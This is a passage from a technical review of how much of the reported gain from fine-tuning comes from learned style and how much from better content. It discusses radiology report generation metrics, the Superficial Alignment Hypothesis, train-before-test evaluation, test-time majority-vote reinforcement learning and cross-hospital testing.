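An older experiment comes closer to holding content fixed. In *Style-Aware Radiology Report Generation with RadGraph and Few-Shot Prompting*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2023) split report writing into two steps. A first model lists findings from the X-ray in RadGraph's terms, such as "lungs clear" and "no pneumothorax". GPT-3.5 then turns the list into a report without access to the image. Its prompt can include pairs of lists and finished reports as examples of the style to imitate.

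To test the second step alone, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 lists that a program had extracted from the radiologists' own reports. They varied only the number of examples, from zero to ten, drawn at random from the MIMIC-CXR training reports. They then tested the whole system, with findings predicted from the image. For comparison, they trained a model with the same architecture as the first step to write full reports directly. All BLEU scores here are BLEU-2.

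| Metric | Radiologist's findings, no examples | Radiologist's findings, 10 examples | Predicted findings, no examples | Predicted findings, 10 examples | Model trained on full reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.388 | 0.466 | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.184 |
| BERTScore | 0.568 | 0.657 | 0.333 | 0.357 | 0.378 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.722 | 0.733 | 0.228 | 0.224 | 0.186 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.843 | 0.853 | 0.394 | 0.390 | 0.352 |
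| RadCliQ (lower is better) | 1.357 | 1.107 | 3.527 | 3.485 | 3.553 |

When the model was given the radiologist's findings, ten examples raised BLEU by 20% and BERTScore by 16%, but raised RadGraph F1 by less than 2%. RadCliQ, which includes BLEU and BERTScore, improved by 18% even though the findings were the same.

These figures probably understate the effect of style. The lists keep the radiologist's terms in their original order, including every normal finding that RadGraph extracted. They therefore gave GPT-3.5 much of the reference's vocabulary, such as whether to use "cardiomegaly" or "enlarged heart". Even so, RadGraph F1 was only 0.733. GPT-3.5 may have dropped or altered some findings, and the extraction program makes mistakes, but some of the shortfall probably comes from harmless differences in wording.

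The results with predicted findings also show that BLEU depends on content as well as style. Without examples, BLEU was 0.162 with predicted findings and 0.388 with the radiologist's, a much larger difference than ten examples made in either condition. Part of this difference comes from the borrowed vocabulary, but a report that describes the wrong findings is also less likely to match the reference's wording.

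The two-step system identified findings better than the model trained on full reports, with a RadGraph F1 of 0.228 against 0.186 when no examples were given. This fits the idea that much of what a model learns in standard training is wording. RadGraph F1 gives the two-step system an advantage, because its first model was trained to produce the same kind of terms that the metric counts. But the two-step system also scored higher on CheXbert similarity, which uses a different program.

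Yan and colleagues consider RadCliQ their most important metric because it agrees best with radiologists' judgements. With ten examples, the two-step system beats the directly trained model on RadCliQ by 0.068. Adding the examples accounted for 0.042 of that gain but slightly lowered RadGraph F1 and CheXbert similarity. All these differences are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 0.03 on each RadCliQ score. Still, a reader who took RadCliQ as a measure of clinical accuracy would have mistaken a largely stylistic improvement for a clinical one.

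The team also tested whether the system could imitate individual radiologists. Four radiologists wrote reports on 40 X-rays in their usual style. Three physicians each read 23 sets of four reports and tried to pick out the one written by AI. Each set had three reports by one radiologist and one that the system had written in that radiologist's style. The physicians succeeded in 14 of 69 attempts, or 20%, where guessing would give 25%. With so few attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 31%. They mostly gave word choice, grammar or writing style as their reason for suspecting a report.

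They had to identify the AI-written report, not judge which reports were correct, and the four reports in each set described different X-rays. The same system scored a RadGraph F1 of only about 0.22 on the MIMIC-CXR test set when it generated reports from images. A report can therefore pass for a particular radiologist's work even when its findings differ greatly from those the radiologist would have reported.

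### A style-only baseline

Developers could use random examples as a control in almost any fine-tuning study. Before training, they would put a fixed set of reports from the target hospital in the untuned model's prompt and run the usual test. This gives a style-only baseline, which splits the fine-tuning gain into two parts:

Gain = (untuned with examples − untuned) + (fine-tuned − untuned with examples)

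The hospital can get the first part of the gain without any training. That part includes knowing the required answer format, which general models can also learn from a few examples. Only the second part can count as evidence that training improved the content, and it isn't proof, because thousands of reports may teach a style more thoroughly than ten do.

Yan and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this method. The model trained on 213,501 full reports scored 0.022 higher on BLEU than the two-step system without examples. Adding ten random example reports to the two-step system's prompt closed 0.018 of that gap, and the remaining 0.004 is within the margin of error. On BERTScore, the examples closed 0.024 of a 0.045 gap. The test is rough because the two systems also differ in how well they detect findings.

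A single random set of examples may come from a few unusual writers, so developers should repeat the test with several sets and report the spread. They should also check that the examples don't change the reports' content, for instance by comparing CheXbert labels with and without them. In Yan and colleagues' first test, most of the rise in BLEU came from the first five examples (0.388 to 0.460), and the next five added only 0.006. A short prompt may therefore be enough, although a different model might need more examples.

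Small models that read images may not follow examples as well as GPT-4o does, which would make the baseline too low and the training look better than it was. In that case, a separate language model could rewrite the untuned model's reports in the hospital's style, as GPT-3.5 did with the lists of findings. It couldn't detect anything new without seeing the images, but someone would still need to check the rewrites for added claims. If this rewriting raised MedGemma's untuned reports from 21.9 to nearly 30.3 on RadGraph F1, style could explain almost the whole gain from tuning.

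The subtraction also assumes that a given change of style raises every model's score by the same amount. In Yan and colleagues' tests, ten examples raised BLEU by 0.078 when the findings came from the radiologist but by only 0.018 when they came from the image, because matching phrases help only where the generated and reference reports describe the same thing. If fine-tuning improves a model's findings as well as its style, the change of style will raise its score more than it would raise the untuned model's. The baseline will then be too low, and some of the effect of style will look like better content.

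## Experiments that give every model the same practice before the test

In Yan and colleagues' tests, putting a few example reports in the prompt brought a model's BLEU score close to that of a fully trained model. Researchers who study chatbots have claimed more generally that post-training mostly teaches a model how to answer and adds little to its knowledge. If they are right, many fine-tuning gains should shrink or disappear once every model has practised the form of the test.

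### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, gave the claim its best-known form and its name, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. They propose that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, their term for the post-training that turns a model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

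LIMA is a version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from online question-and-answer sites and similar forums, and researchers wrote or edited the rest. The questions varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

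This evidence consists of preference votes. If voters reward a confident tone and clear structure, a model that has learned only those will do well after a few examples. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a model can learn to please readers, but not whether longer training would make its answers more accurate.

### Models that imitate ChatGPT

Votes of this kind can be badly misleading. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on roughly 100,000 ChatGPT answers to a wide range of questions. Crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

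The imitation models closely matched ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT had answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time, and the model with the most imitation training did so 81% of the time. When ChatGPT answered the same prompts again, it wrote a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model each explained how one reinforcement learning method improves on another. Both answers had an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was completely wrong.

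The imitation models did no better than their base models on tests with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to general prompts | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 questions and answers by ChatGPT, modelled on the test | 22 | 27 |

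Gudibande and colleagues conclude that broad imitation copies ChatGPT's style without its accuracy, while narrow imitation can work, but answer format may explain part of both results. The test counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches an expected one, and the prompts gave these models no examples of the required format. Training on conversations teaches a model to write paragraphs, so it may lose points even when a paragraph contains the right name. The 6,000 targeted examples used for narrow imitation had answers of a few words, as the test requires. Gudibande and colleagues also suspect that the drops in score come from a conflict between conversational training data and the tests.

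Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, are better evidence that the models learned few new facts. The prompt included five worked examples that showed the required format, but broad imitation still did not improve scores.

### Gains that continue after the format is learned

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The first copy solved 14.7% of new GSM8K problems and the second solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o judged pairs of answers using LIMA's instructions, it preferred the less accurate copy in 84.4% of cases and the more accurate one in 0.24%.

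They then varied the number of training examples, D. Accuracy, P, kept rising with D, roughly following a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where b is a fitted constant. GPT-4o classified the errors in the wrong answers. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall up to the full training set of 7,500. The trend was similar on a private set of new problems, so memorised test questions are unlikely to explain it.

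This is good evidence that a small set of examples is not always enough. It is weaker evidence that the model acquired new reasoning ability, because further practice might instead help it use an existing ability more consistently.

A second experiment by the same team has a similar ambiguity. The team wrote questions about 100 news events that occurred after Llama-3's training data ended, and put the relevant event in the prompt. The base model, which had only been pretrained, answered 49% of the direct questions and 34% of the two-step questions. Another copy, which the team had first trained on older two-step questions, answered 86% and 71%.

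Raghavendra and colleagues interpret this as a better ability to use new knowledge. But a model that fails half the time to repeat a fact from its prompt probably has trouble with the form of the task. They also trained the base model on LIMA's examples, which teach general question answering. It then answered 58% of the direct questions and 48% of the two-step ones. General practice therefore accounts for 14 of the 37 points gained on two-step questions. The other 23 could come from better reasoning or from familiarity with that type of question.

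### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate the superficial part directly. Most of a language model's layers convert the text so far into a vector h. A final matrix W, the output layer, then gives every possible next token a score:

scores = W × h

The team adjusted only W in the base version of LLaMA 2, leaving the other layers unchanged. They trained the adjustment to bring the model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of LLaMA 2-Chat, the post-trained version. They call whatever this recovers superficial because the model still processes the text in the same way and only its choice of words changes.

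| Test | Model size | Base model | New output layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, accuracy | 7B | 0.037 | 0.140 | 0.230 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 13B | 0.066 | 0.226 | 0.324 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 7B | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 13B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 7B | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 13B | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

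The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in toxicity, 58% of the gain in mathematics, and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of factual answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely superficial but that reasoning and the use of context depend on something deeper.

The 58% isn't simply the share due to style, as one of their examples shows. The problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts, 2 dozen cupcakes and 6 dozen cheesecakes, each with its own price per dozen. The base model just added the three prices. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right number of dozens, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat model got the correct total.

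Starting an answer with "To find" is a change of wording, but it led the model to a better method. Writing out the steps is also part of an answer's style, and it can make the content more accurate. The other 42% may not all be ability either, because a new output layer may be too simple to reproduce every stylistic habit.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by measuring how long a program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model. High scores can require programs of megabytes or even gigabytes if the model has only been pretrained, but less than a kilobyte can be enough after post-training. The paper interprets this to mean that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it far easier to reach. But a program of several gigabytes can contain a lot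 of new information, so post-training may also add some ability.

### Train-before-test

If a base model has an ability that it doesn't display on a test, comparing it with a fine-tuned model is unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, propose to deal with this by giving every model the same practice:

1. Collect training examples of the same task as the test, without using the test's own questions.
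2. Fine-tune every model in the comparison on all of these examples.
3. Score the models on the test and compare them.

They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became available to every athlete. Similarly, developers can legitimately include exam-style questions in a model's training data, but the scores then depend partly on how much of this practice each model has had.

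The team compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after. They fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the level at which scores begin to rise above chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. For practice, the team used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems.

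| Test | Newer models' lead before practice, in points | Lead after practice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) provide the best evidence that format matters. These two tests are usually scored by checking which of four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Scored that way, the newer models had no significant lead. They led only when the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to choose one. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead disappeared there too. The questions were the same in both formats, so the lead seems to have come from skill at multiple choice rather than greater knowledge.

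Another of their experiments resembles an ordinary fine-tuning study. The researchers fine-tuned copies of older models on the practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. After both groups had trained on the practice data, their lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

That result confirms that the procedure can remove an advantage, but it doesn't show what the advantage was. Both groups had trained on the same material by the end, so the lead would have disappeared whether that material taught a format or mathematics.

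Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method to 61 models and 24 tests. They fine-tuned each model separately for each test, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and checked whether different tests ranked the models in the same order. The average Kendall's τ between two tests was 0.52 without practice and 0.76 with it, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. The τ between the two medical tests rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

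More consistent rankings aren't necessarily more accurate, because the practice might have biased them all in the same way, for example by favouring models that learn quickly from fine-tuning. The team has some evidence against this. Before any practice, they measured how well each base model predicted recent text from Wikipedia and two other sites. The resulting ranking agreed well with the rankings after practice (τ = 0.78), though the agreement was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

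Zhang and colleagues describe a model's score after practice as a measure of its potential, and regard its ordinary score as better evidence that it is ready for use. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model on its own reports should care more about potential. One that will use the model without fine-tuning needs the ordinary score, even if much of that score reflects familiarity with the task.

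### One labelled example and a majority vote

Train-before-test depends on finding suitable practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned the same small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Such a difference could easily change which of two models appears better.

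Their alternative, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, needs only one example with a known answer. In the first stage, the model answers this one problem many times, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct attempts. In the second stage, it practises on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It writes 32 answers to each question, and the most common final answer serves as the correct one:

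reward = 1 if an answer matches the majority, and 0 otherwise

If the model gets a problem right in 18 of its 32 attempts, its average score on that problem is 56%. Practice that rewards the most common answer can raise that score to nearly 100%. But if only 10 attempts are right and 15 give the same wrong answer, it can lower the score from 31% to nearly zero. This practice makes a model more consistent, which helps as long as its most common answer is usually right.

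Wang and Heckel gave the same practice to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, and to versions that various teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After this practice, the average lead nearly vanished, and the base model scored higher than several of the fine-tuned versions.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, trained on the output of a much stronger reasoning model, kept a consistent lead, so practice evidently doesn't erase every difference. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning itself. The result fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation works better when the training data concentrate on the tested task.

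A smaller comparison with a Llama model gives exact figures. Oat-Zero-3B is a version of this base model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

| Model | MATH500, published | MATH500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Oat-Zero-3B | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Difference | 49.4 | 5.75 | 14.6 | 2.94 |

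The model can solve 40% of the problems after very little instruction, so it clearly could already do much of the mathematics they require. Its original score of 0.6 must largely reflect formatting failures, such as not stating a final answer where the checking program looks for one. But the remaining gap isn't negligible. On OlympiadBench, which has harder problems, the fine-tuned model still solves nearly a third more than the base model.

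The scores from before and after practice are not fully comparable. The earlier scores come from previous papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves, with answers limited to 3,072 tokens. The fine-tuned Llama model scored lower after practice, possibly because Wang and Heckel's test conditions were stricter or because the practice did some harm. The token limit could also lower the scores of models that reason at length, which may include some of the fine-tuned ones. To separate these effects, Wang and Heckel would need to test every model under their own conditions before practice too.

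Otherwise the method looks stable. Changing the labelled example altered the MATH500 score by less than one point. Models also scored about the same on 250 problems they hadn't practised on as on the 250 they had.

### Clinical decisions

Wang and Heckel also used MIMIC-CDM, a test in which a model must diagnose real patients. In the version they chose, the model receives one prompt containing the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging reports as text. The prompt has no images, so the test doesn't measure how well a model reads X-rays. MIMIC-CDM has no training set, and having doctors write one would be expensive.

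The small general model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% before practice, which is worse than random guessing, and 42.3% afterwards. The instruction-tuned MedGemma 4B improved from 69.4% to 86%. Two general models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reached about the same accuracy as the doctors in an earlier study.

The method can fail completely without the labelled case. When the researchers left it out for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its answers and scored 25.0%. If all the attempts agree, each earns the full reward, even when the diagnosis is wrong.

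This failure also raises a question about what the models learned in the successful runs. The test has only a few possible diagnoses, so practising on its cases can teach a model which ones to expect, which would raise its score without improving its understanding of the patients. This advantage goes beyond format, since a doctor who knew that every patient had one of a few diseases would also make fewer mistakes. MedGemma's gain of nearly 17 points shows that its first score underestimated what it could do on this test, but is much weaker evidence of how it would do on a ward where patients may have any disease.

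### What a vanished gap can mean

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains are "artifacts of task familiarity". To see what this inference assumes, suppose that a score is the sum of ability and task familiarity, and that practice makes all the models equally familiar with the task. Practice may also add some ability. The gap after practice is then

remaining gap = ability gained from fine-tuning − (ability the base model gains from practice − ability the fine-tuned model gains from practice)

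The remaining gap can be zero either because fine-tuning added no ability or because practice taught the base model what the fine-tuned model had already learned. A student who has never taken algebra may catch up with the class after a month of lessons, but that doesn't mean the class had learned only how to fill in the exam paper.

The second explanation is more plausible for some kinds of practice than for others. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems could well teach a small model some mathematics, so this explanation may apply to the GSM8K results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. It applies less to their comparison of formats, because changing the format alone made the lead appear or disappear.

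Wang and Heckel's practice includes only one correct answer, so it can hardly teach new mathematical facts. It can still make a model's reasoning more reliable by rewarding lines of thought that usually lead to the same result. Much of the original fine-tuning also used reinforcement learning and may have worked in a similar way. In a test with a smaller model on MATH500, majority-vote practice alone produced a larger gain than the single labelled example. If the model had needed only to see the format, the labelled example should have provided most of the benefit. But models also learn the format from majority-vote practice, so this result doesn't show whether the gain came from learning the format or from better reasoning.

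The good results on unpractised problems don't distinguish the two explanations, because both a better grasp of the format and better reasoning would carry over to new problems. The results do make it unlikely that the model had merely learned the answers to particular questions.

A third explanation is that the base model had already been exposed to the test. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on new versions of problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest that Wang and Heckel also used. The new versions required the same computation with different inputs. Accuracy fell by 13.2 points more than it did on a control set, and all 16 models showed this extra drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models can reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that are not in their prompts. If a model produces a memorized answer only occasionally, majority-vote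 practice can make it produce that answer reliably. Repeating Wang and Heckel's comparison on altered problems would show how much this exposure affects the results.

To help separate format from reasoning, researchers could run a control experiment that rewards the base model for any answer in the required form, right or wrong, and then tests it. If this closed the gap with the fine-tuned models, format would be the likely cause. If the gap closed only when the majority vote was added, the fine-tuned models had probably also gained some consistency in reasoning. Even then, the original gain would have been cheap to reproduce, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for fine-tuning.

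### The same practice for report writing

For radiology reports, the simplest version of train-before-test would not separate style from correctness. MedGemma gained 8.4 points from training on MIMIC-CXR reports. Giving the original model the same practice would mean fine-tuning it on MIMIC-CXR too, which is how the tuned version was made. The gap would close whether that training had taught the model to recognise effusions or to write like a Boston radiologist. In a mathematics test, a developer can at least try to teach the format separately, but a radiologist's report combines style and content in every sentence.

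The practice material therefore has to teach style while revealing as little as possible about how to read images. Before reporting on new X-rays, both models could be trained on Yan and colleagues' task of turning lists of findings back into reports, without any images. The models would still learn some content, because the reports reveal how common each finding is. Training on text alone could also make a model rely less on images. Researchers would have to check for both problems by testing whether the models recognise the same conditions before and after practice.

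The majority vote needs even more change. Thirty-two drafts of a report will rarely have the same wording, so there is no most common answer to reward. Wang and Heckel similarly exclude computer code from their method because agreement between outputs is a poor guide to whether code is correct. A program such as CheXbert could label the findings in each draft, allowing a vote on each finding. But if only 12 of the 32 drafts mention a faint effusion, the vote would mark it absent, and practice would teach the model to stop mentioning it. Most findings are absent from most X-rays, so the model could drift towards writing a normal report for everyone, much as Qwen2.5-1.5B settled on appendicitis. The vote also wouldn't teach style, since the labels don't record wording.

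Testing several amounts of practice would probably be more informative than testing one. Researchers could give both versions of MedGemma 10, 100 and 1,000 practice reports, and measure the gap on RadGraph F1 and on the labelled conditions each time. In Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics experiment, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning improved for much longer. A department's style may take more than 100 reports to learn. Still, if most of the 8.4 points disappeared within the first 100 reports, while recognition of the conditions stayed the same, style would be by far the more likely explanation for the gain.

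## Tests at other hospitals

If fine-tuning teaches a model one department's way of writing, the gain should shrink when the model reports on another hospital's X-rays and that hospital's radiologists supply the references. But hospitals differ in far more than writing style, so the size of the fall in score does not prove whether the model had learned only house style or had learned to interpret images.

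### What changes with the hospital

*Fine-Tuning Healthcare AI Models* (2025), a post by jamesonmerkow on a Microsoft blog, lists many of the differences between hospitals. They use different scanners and settings. One may treat mostly children and another mostly elderly people, and some diseases are more common in some regions. Referring doctors may write a full history or a few words. All of these differences can make a model's observations worse. Reporting conventions and wording also differ, which can lower the model's score even if its observations are as good as before.

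A hospital's mix of diseases can change a model's score even if the model's skill and the wording of reports stay the same. Suppose a model detects 80% of pleural effusions and wrongly reports an effusion in 10% of patients without one. If 30 of every 100 patients have an effusion, the model finds 24, misses 6 and raises 7 false alarms, so its F1 is 48/61, or 0.79. If 5 of every 100 have one, it finds 4, misses 1 and raises 9.5 false alarms on average, so its F1 is 8/18.5, or 0.43. Word-overlap scores may well move in the opposite direction, because a hospital with less disease has more normal reports, and their stock sentences are easy to match.

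A score that holds steady at a new hospital can also mislead. Reports from American hospitals share many phrases, so a model that learned to write "No pneumothorax" in Boston will earn credit for it in California. *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the two largest public collections, from Boston and Stanford, as notably similar in reporting style. Easier cases at the new hospital can also hide a loss of skill on unfamiliar scanners.

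Wording alone can produce a large fall, as the six-hospital rewriting experiment in *ReXamine-Global* showed. But that experiment kept the cases fixed, while an ordinary test at another hospital also changes the cases.

### Four test sets and a leaderboard

Most comparisons of X-ray reporting models use four collections. The table gives the size of each test set on ReXrank, the public leaderboard run by Zhang and colleagues.

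| Collection | Source | Test studies |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One hospital in Boston | 2,347 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford | 200 |
| IU X-ray | Indiana | 590 |
| ReXGradient, private test set | 67 sites across the United States | 10,000 |

ReXrank ranks models separately on each collection, by the inverse of RadCliQ. In September 2026, according to Jeong and colleagues, it ranked 29 models that write only the findings and, in a separate ranking, 9 that also write the impression. In their rewriting experiment, rankings by RadCliQ typically changed more than those by any other clinical metric, so a model may rank higher on one collection than on another simply because its writing style is closer to that of the reference reports there.

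Whether a ReXrank score comes from a familiar hospital depends on the model's training data. Most of the models were trained on MIMIC-CXR. The private ReXGradient set was once unfamiliar to nearly all models, but *ReXGradient-160K* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) released 160,000 other studies from 79 American sites, including 140,000 for training. A model trained on those studies has seen many reports from the same source as the private set.

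ReXGradient could help separate some of the causes of a fall in scores. *ReXVQA* (2025) reports that each hospital system in the dataset has scanners from several manufacturers. Researchers could compare a model's scores on different makes of scanner within one system, where reporting habits should vary less, or on one make across several systems.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models for a ReXrank competition and found progress, but concluded that significant challenges remained before hospitals could rely on such models. Most models on such a leaderboard differ in training data, architecture and size, so a better way to test what a model learned from training is to compare its performance at the hospital where it was trained with its performance at another.

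### The same model at home and elsewhere

Delbrouck and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the Boston and Stanford reports with fixed headings and bullet points, then fine-tuned three models on the results (CheXagent, MAIRA-2 and a model named CheXpert-Plus after the dataset). They tested the models on held-out reports from the same two sources and on 1,300 studies from providers in eight American states. The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over the three models. The last row compares the diseases that SRR-BERT, the 55-item labeller, finds in the generated and reference reports.

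| Metric | Findings, home → outside | Change | Impression, home → outside | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 2.9 → 5.3 | +83% | 10.0 → 4.5 | −55% |
| ROUGE-L | 20.6 → 17.4 | −15% | 27.7 → 14.3 | −48% |
| BERTScore | 32.9 → 29.3 | −11% | 61.5 → 46.2 | −25% |
| RadGraph F1 | 16.5 → 14.8 | −10% | 20.7 → 4.9 | −77% |
| Disease F1 | 41.5 → 43.4 | +4% | 49.2 → 32.9 | −33% |

Delbrouck and colleagues emphasise that RadGraph F1 fell by less than two points on the findings section, while the text metrics fell by three or more. But RadGraph F1 started lower, and it fell by about the same proportion as BERTScore. They also list BLEU among the metrics that fell, although it rose on the findings section in their own results.

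The disease F1 for the findings section suggests that the models recognised as much disease as before and lost points mainly on wording. This evidence is weaker because every outside report has at least one confirmed abnormality, and a higher rate of disease can raise F1 without any increase in skill. The three models' scores also shifted by almost the same amounts. ROUGE-L, for example, fell by 3.15, 3.13 and 3.15 points. The shifts are so similar that the new test set probably caused them, but they don't show whether the difference lies in the patients or in how the reports are written.

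Every score on the impression section fell steeply, including disease F1. The absence of normal cases in the outside set could explain much of this too. At its own hospital, a model scores well on normal cases by writing that there is no acute disease, but in the outside set that conclusion is always wrong or incomplete. Departments also disagree about which findings belong in the impression, so a model could detect the same abnormalities as the local radiologist and still include the wrong ones.

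A more recent model shows a different pattern. In *CliQ-RRG*, Raghaw, Dar and colleagues (2026) convert each report into yes-or-no questions with answers, followed by a short summary. They trained one version on MIMIC-CXR and another on IU X-ray, then tested both on ReXGradient without further training.

| Training source | Test | BERTScore | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Home | 0.921 | 0.639 | 0.325 |
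| MIMIC-CXR | ReXGradient | 0.897 | 0.581 | 0.289 |
| IU X-ray | Home | 0.903 | 0.445 | 0.267 |
| IU X-ray | ReXGradient | 0.869 | 0.502 | 0.243 |

For the version trained in Boston, BERTScore fell by 3%, CheXbert F1 by 9% and RadGraph F1 by 11%. Raghaw and colleagues call these scores relatively stable, but the two clinical scores fell proportionally more than BERTScore.

Percentage changes are a poor way to compare the two falls, however, because BERTScore varies so little. Among the models the paper compares on MIMIC-CXR, BERTScore ranges only from 0.841 to 0.898, while CheXbert F1 ranges from 0.292 to 0.610. The fall in BERTScore equals 42% of its range and the fall in CheXbert F1 only 18%, though the comparison is rough because the ranges come from ordinary prose reports. Whether the lexical or the clinical score fell more therefore depends on whether the falls are measured as percentages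 or against these ranges. The question-and-answer format may also have hidden a loss of style, since it leaves little room for a department's prose.

The version trained in Indiana scored higher on disease labels with outside data than with Indiana data, with a CheXbert F1 of 0.502 against 0.445. The model was the same in both tests, so the outside cases or references must have been easier for it. A difference in difficulty that can raise a score by 0.057 could also hide a real loss of the same size.

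### Moving a model to a new hospital and training it there

The Microsoft blog post describes the reverse experiment, in which Microsoft's general X-ray model, CXRReportGen, learns a new hospital's style. The data come from a Spanish hospital, where radiologists wrote the reports between 2009 and 2017, and Microsoft used English translations of them. *PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes the collection, which has more than 160,000 images.

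| Metric | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| ROUGE-L | 8.2 | 21.0 |
| RadGraph F1, partial version | 2.8 | 13.1 |
| CheXbert F1, all labels | 43.4 | 53.1 |
| CheXbert F1, five conditions | 38.5 | 40.0 |

The scores before and after fine-tuning come from the same hospital, so differences in patients, scanners or disease mix can't explain the change. ROUGE-2 rose more than sevenfold, while the F1 for five conditions rose by 1.5 points. Fine-tuning evidently changed the wording of the reports far more than the recognition of those conditions.

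jamesonmerkow counts RadGraph F1 as a measure of clinical accuracy, but one of the post's examples shows how wording can affect it. The Spanish radiologist wrote "Radiological signs of COPD", a chronic lung disease. The untuned model described overinflated lungs consistent with emphysema, which is a form of COPD, and added several normal findings. The tuned model reproduced the radiologist's four words exactly. Most text metrics would record a huge improvement, although both models had pointed to much the same disease.

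The rise of nearly 10 points on the full set of CheXbert labels is harder to dismiss. Some of it may come from better recognition and some from following reporting conventions. In the post's other example, the untuned model mentioned a slight collapse in the right lung that the reference didn't, which a label metric would count as a false alarm. The tuned model left it out. It also improved on content by reporting the elongated aorta that the untuned model had missed. But it described the lungs as free of major changes, when the radiologist had seen an abnormal pattern in them.

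Sometimes a low score at a new hospital clearly comes from content. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested a model and two variants on 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. CheXbert F1 was between 0.05 and 0.10, but it rose to 0.46 when the researchers supplied the diagnoses from the reference reports. If the low scores had come only from unfamiliar phrasing, knowing the diagnoses would not have helped so much.

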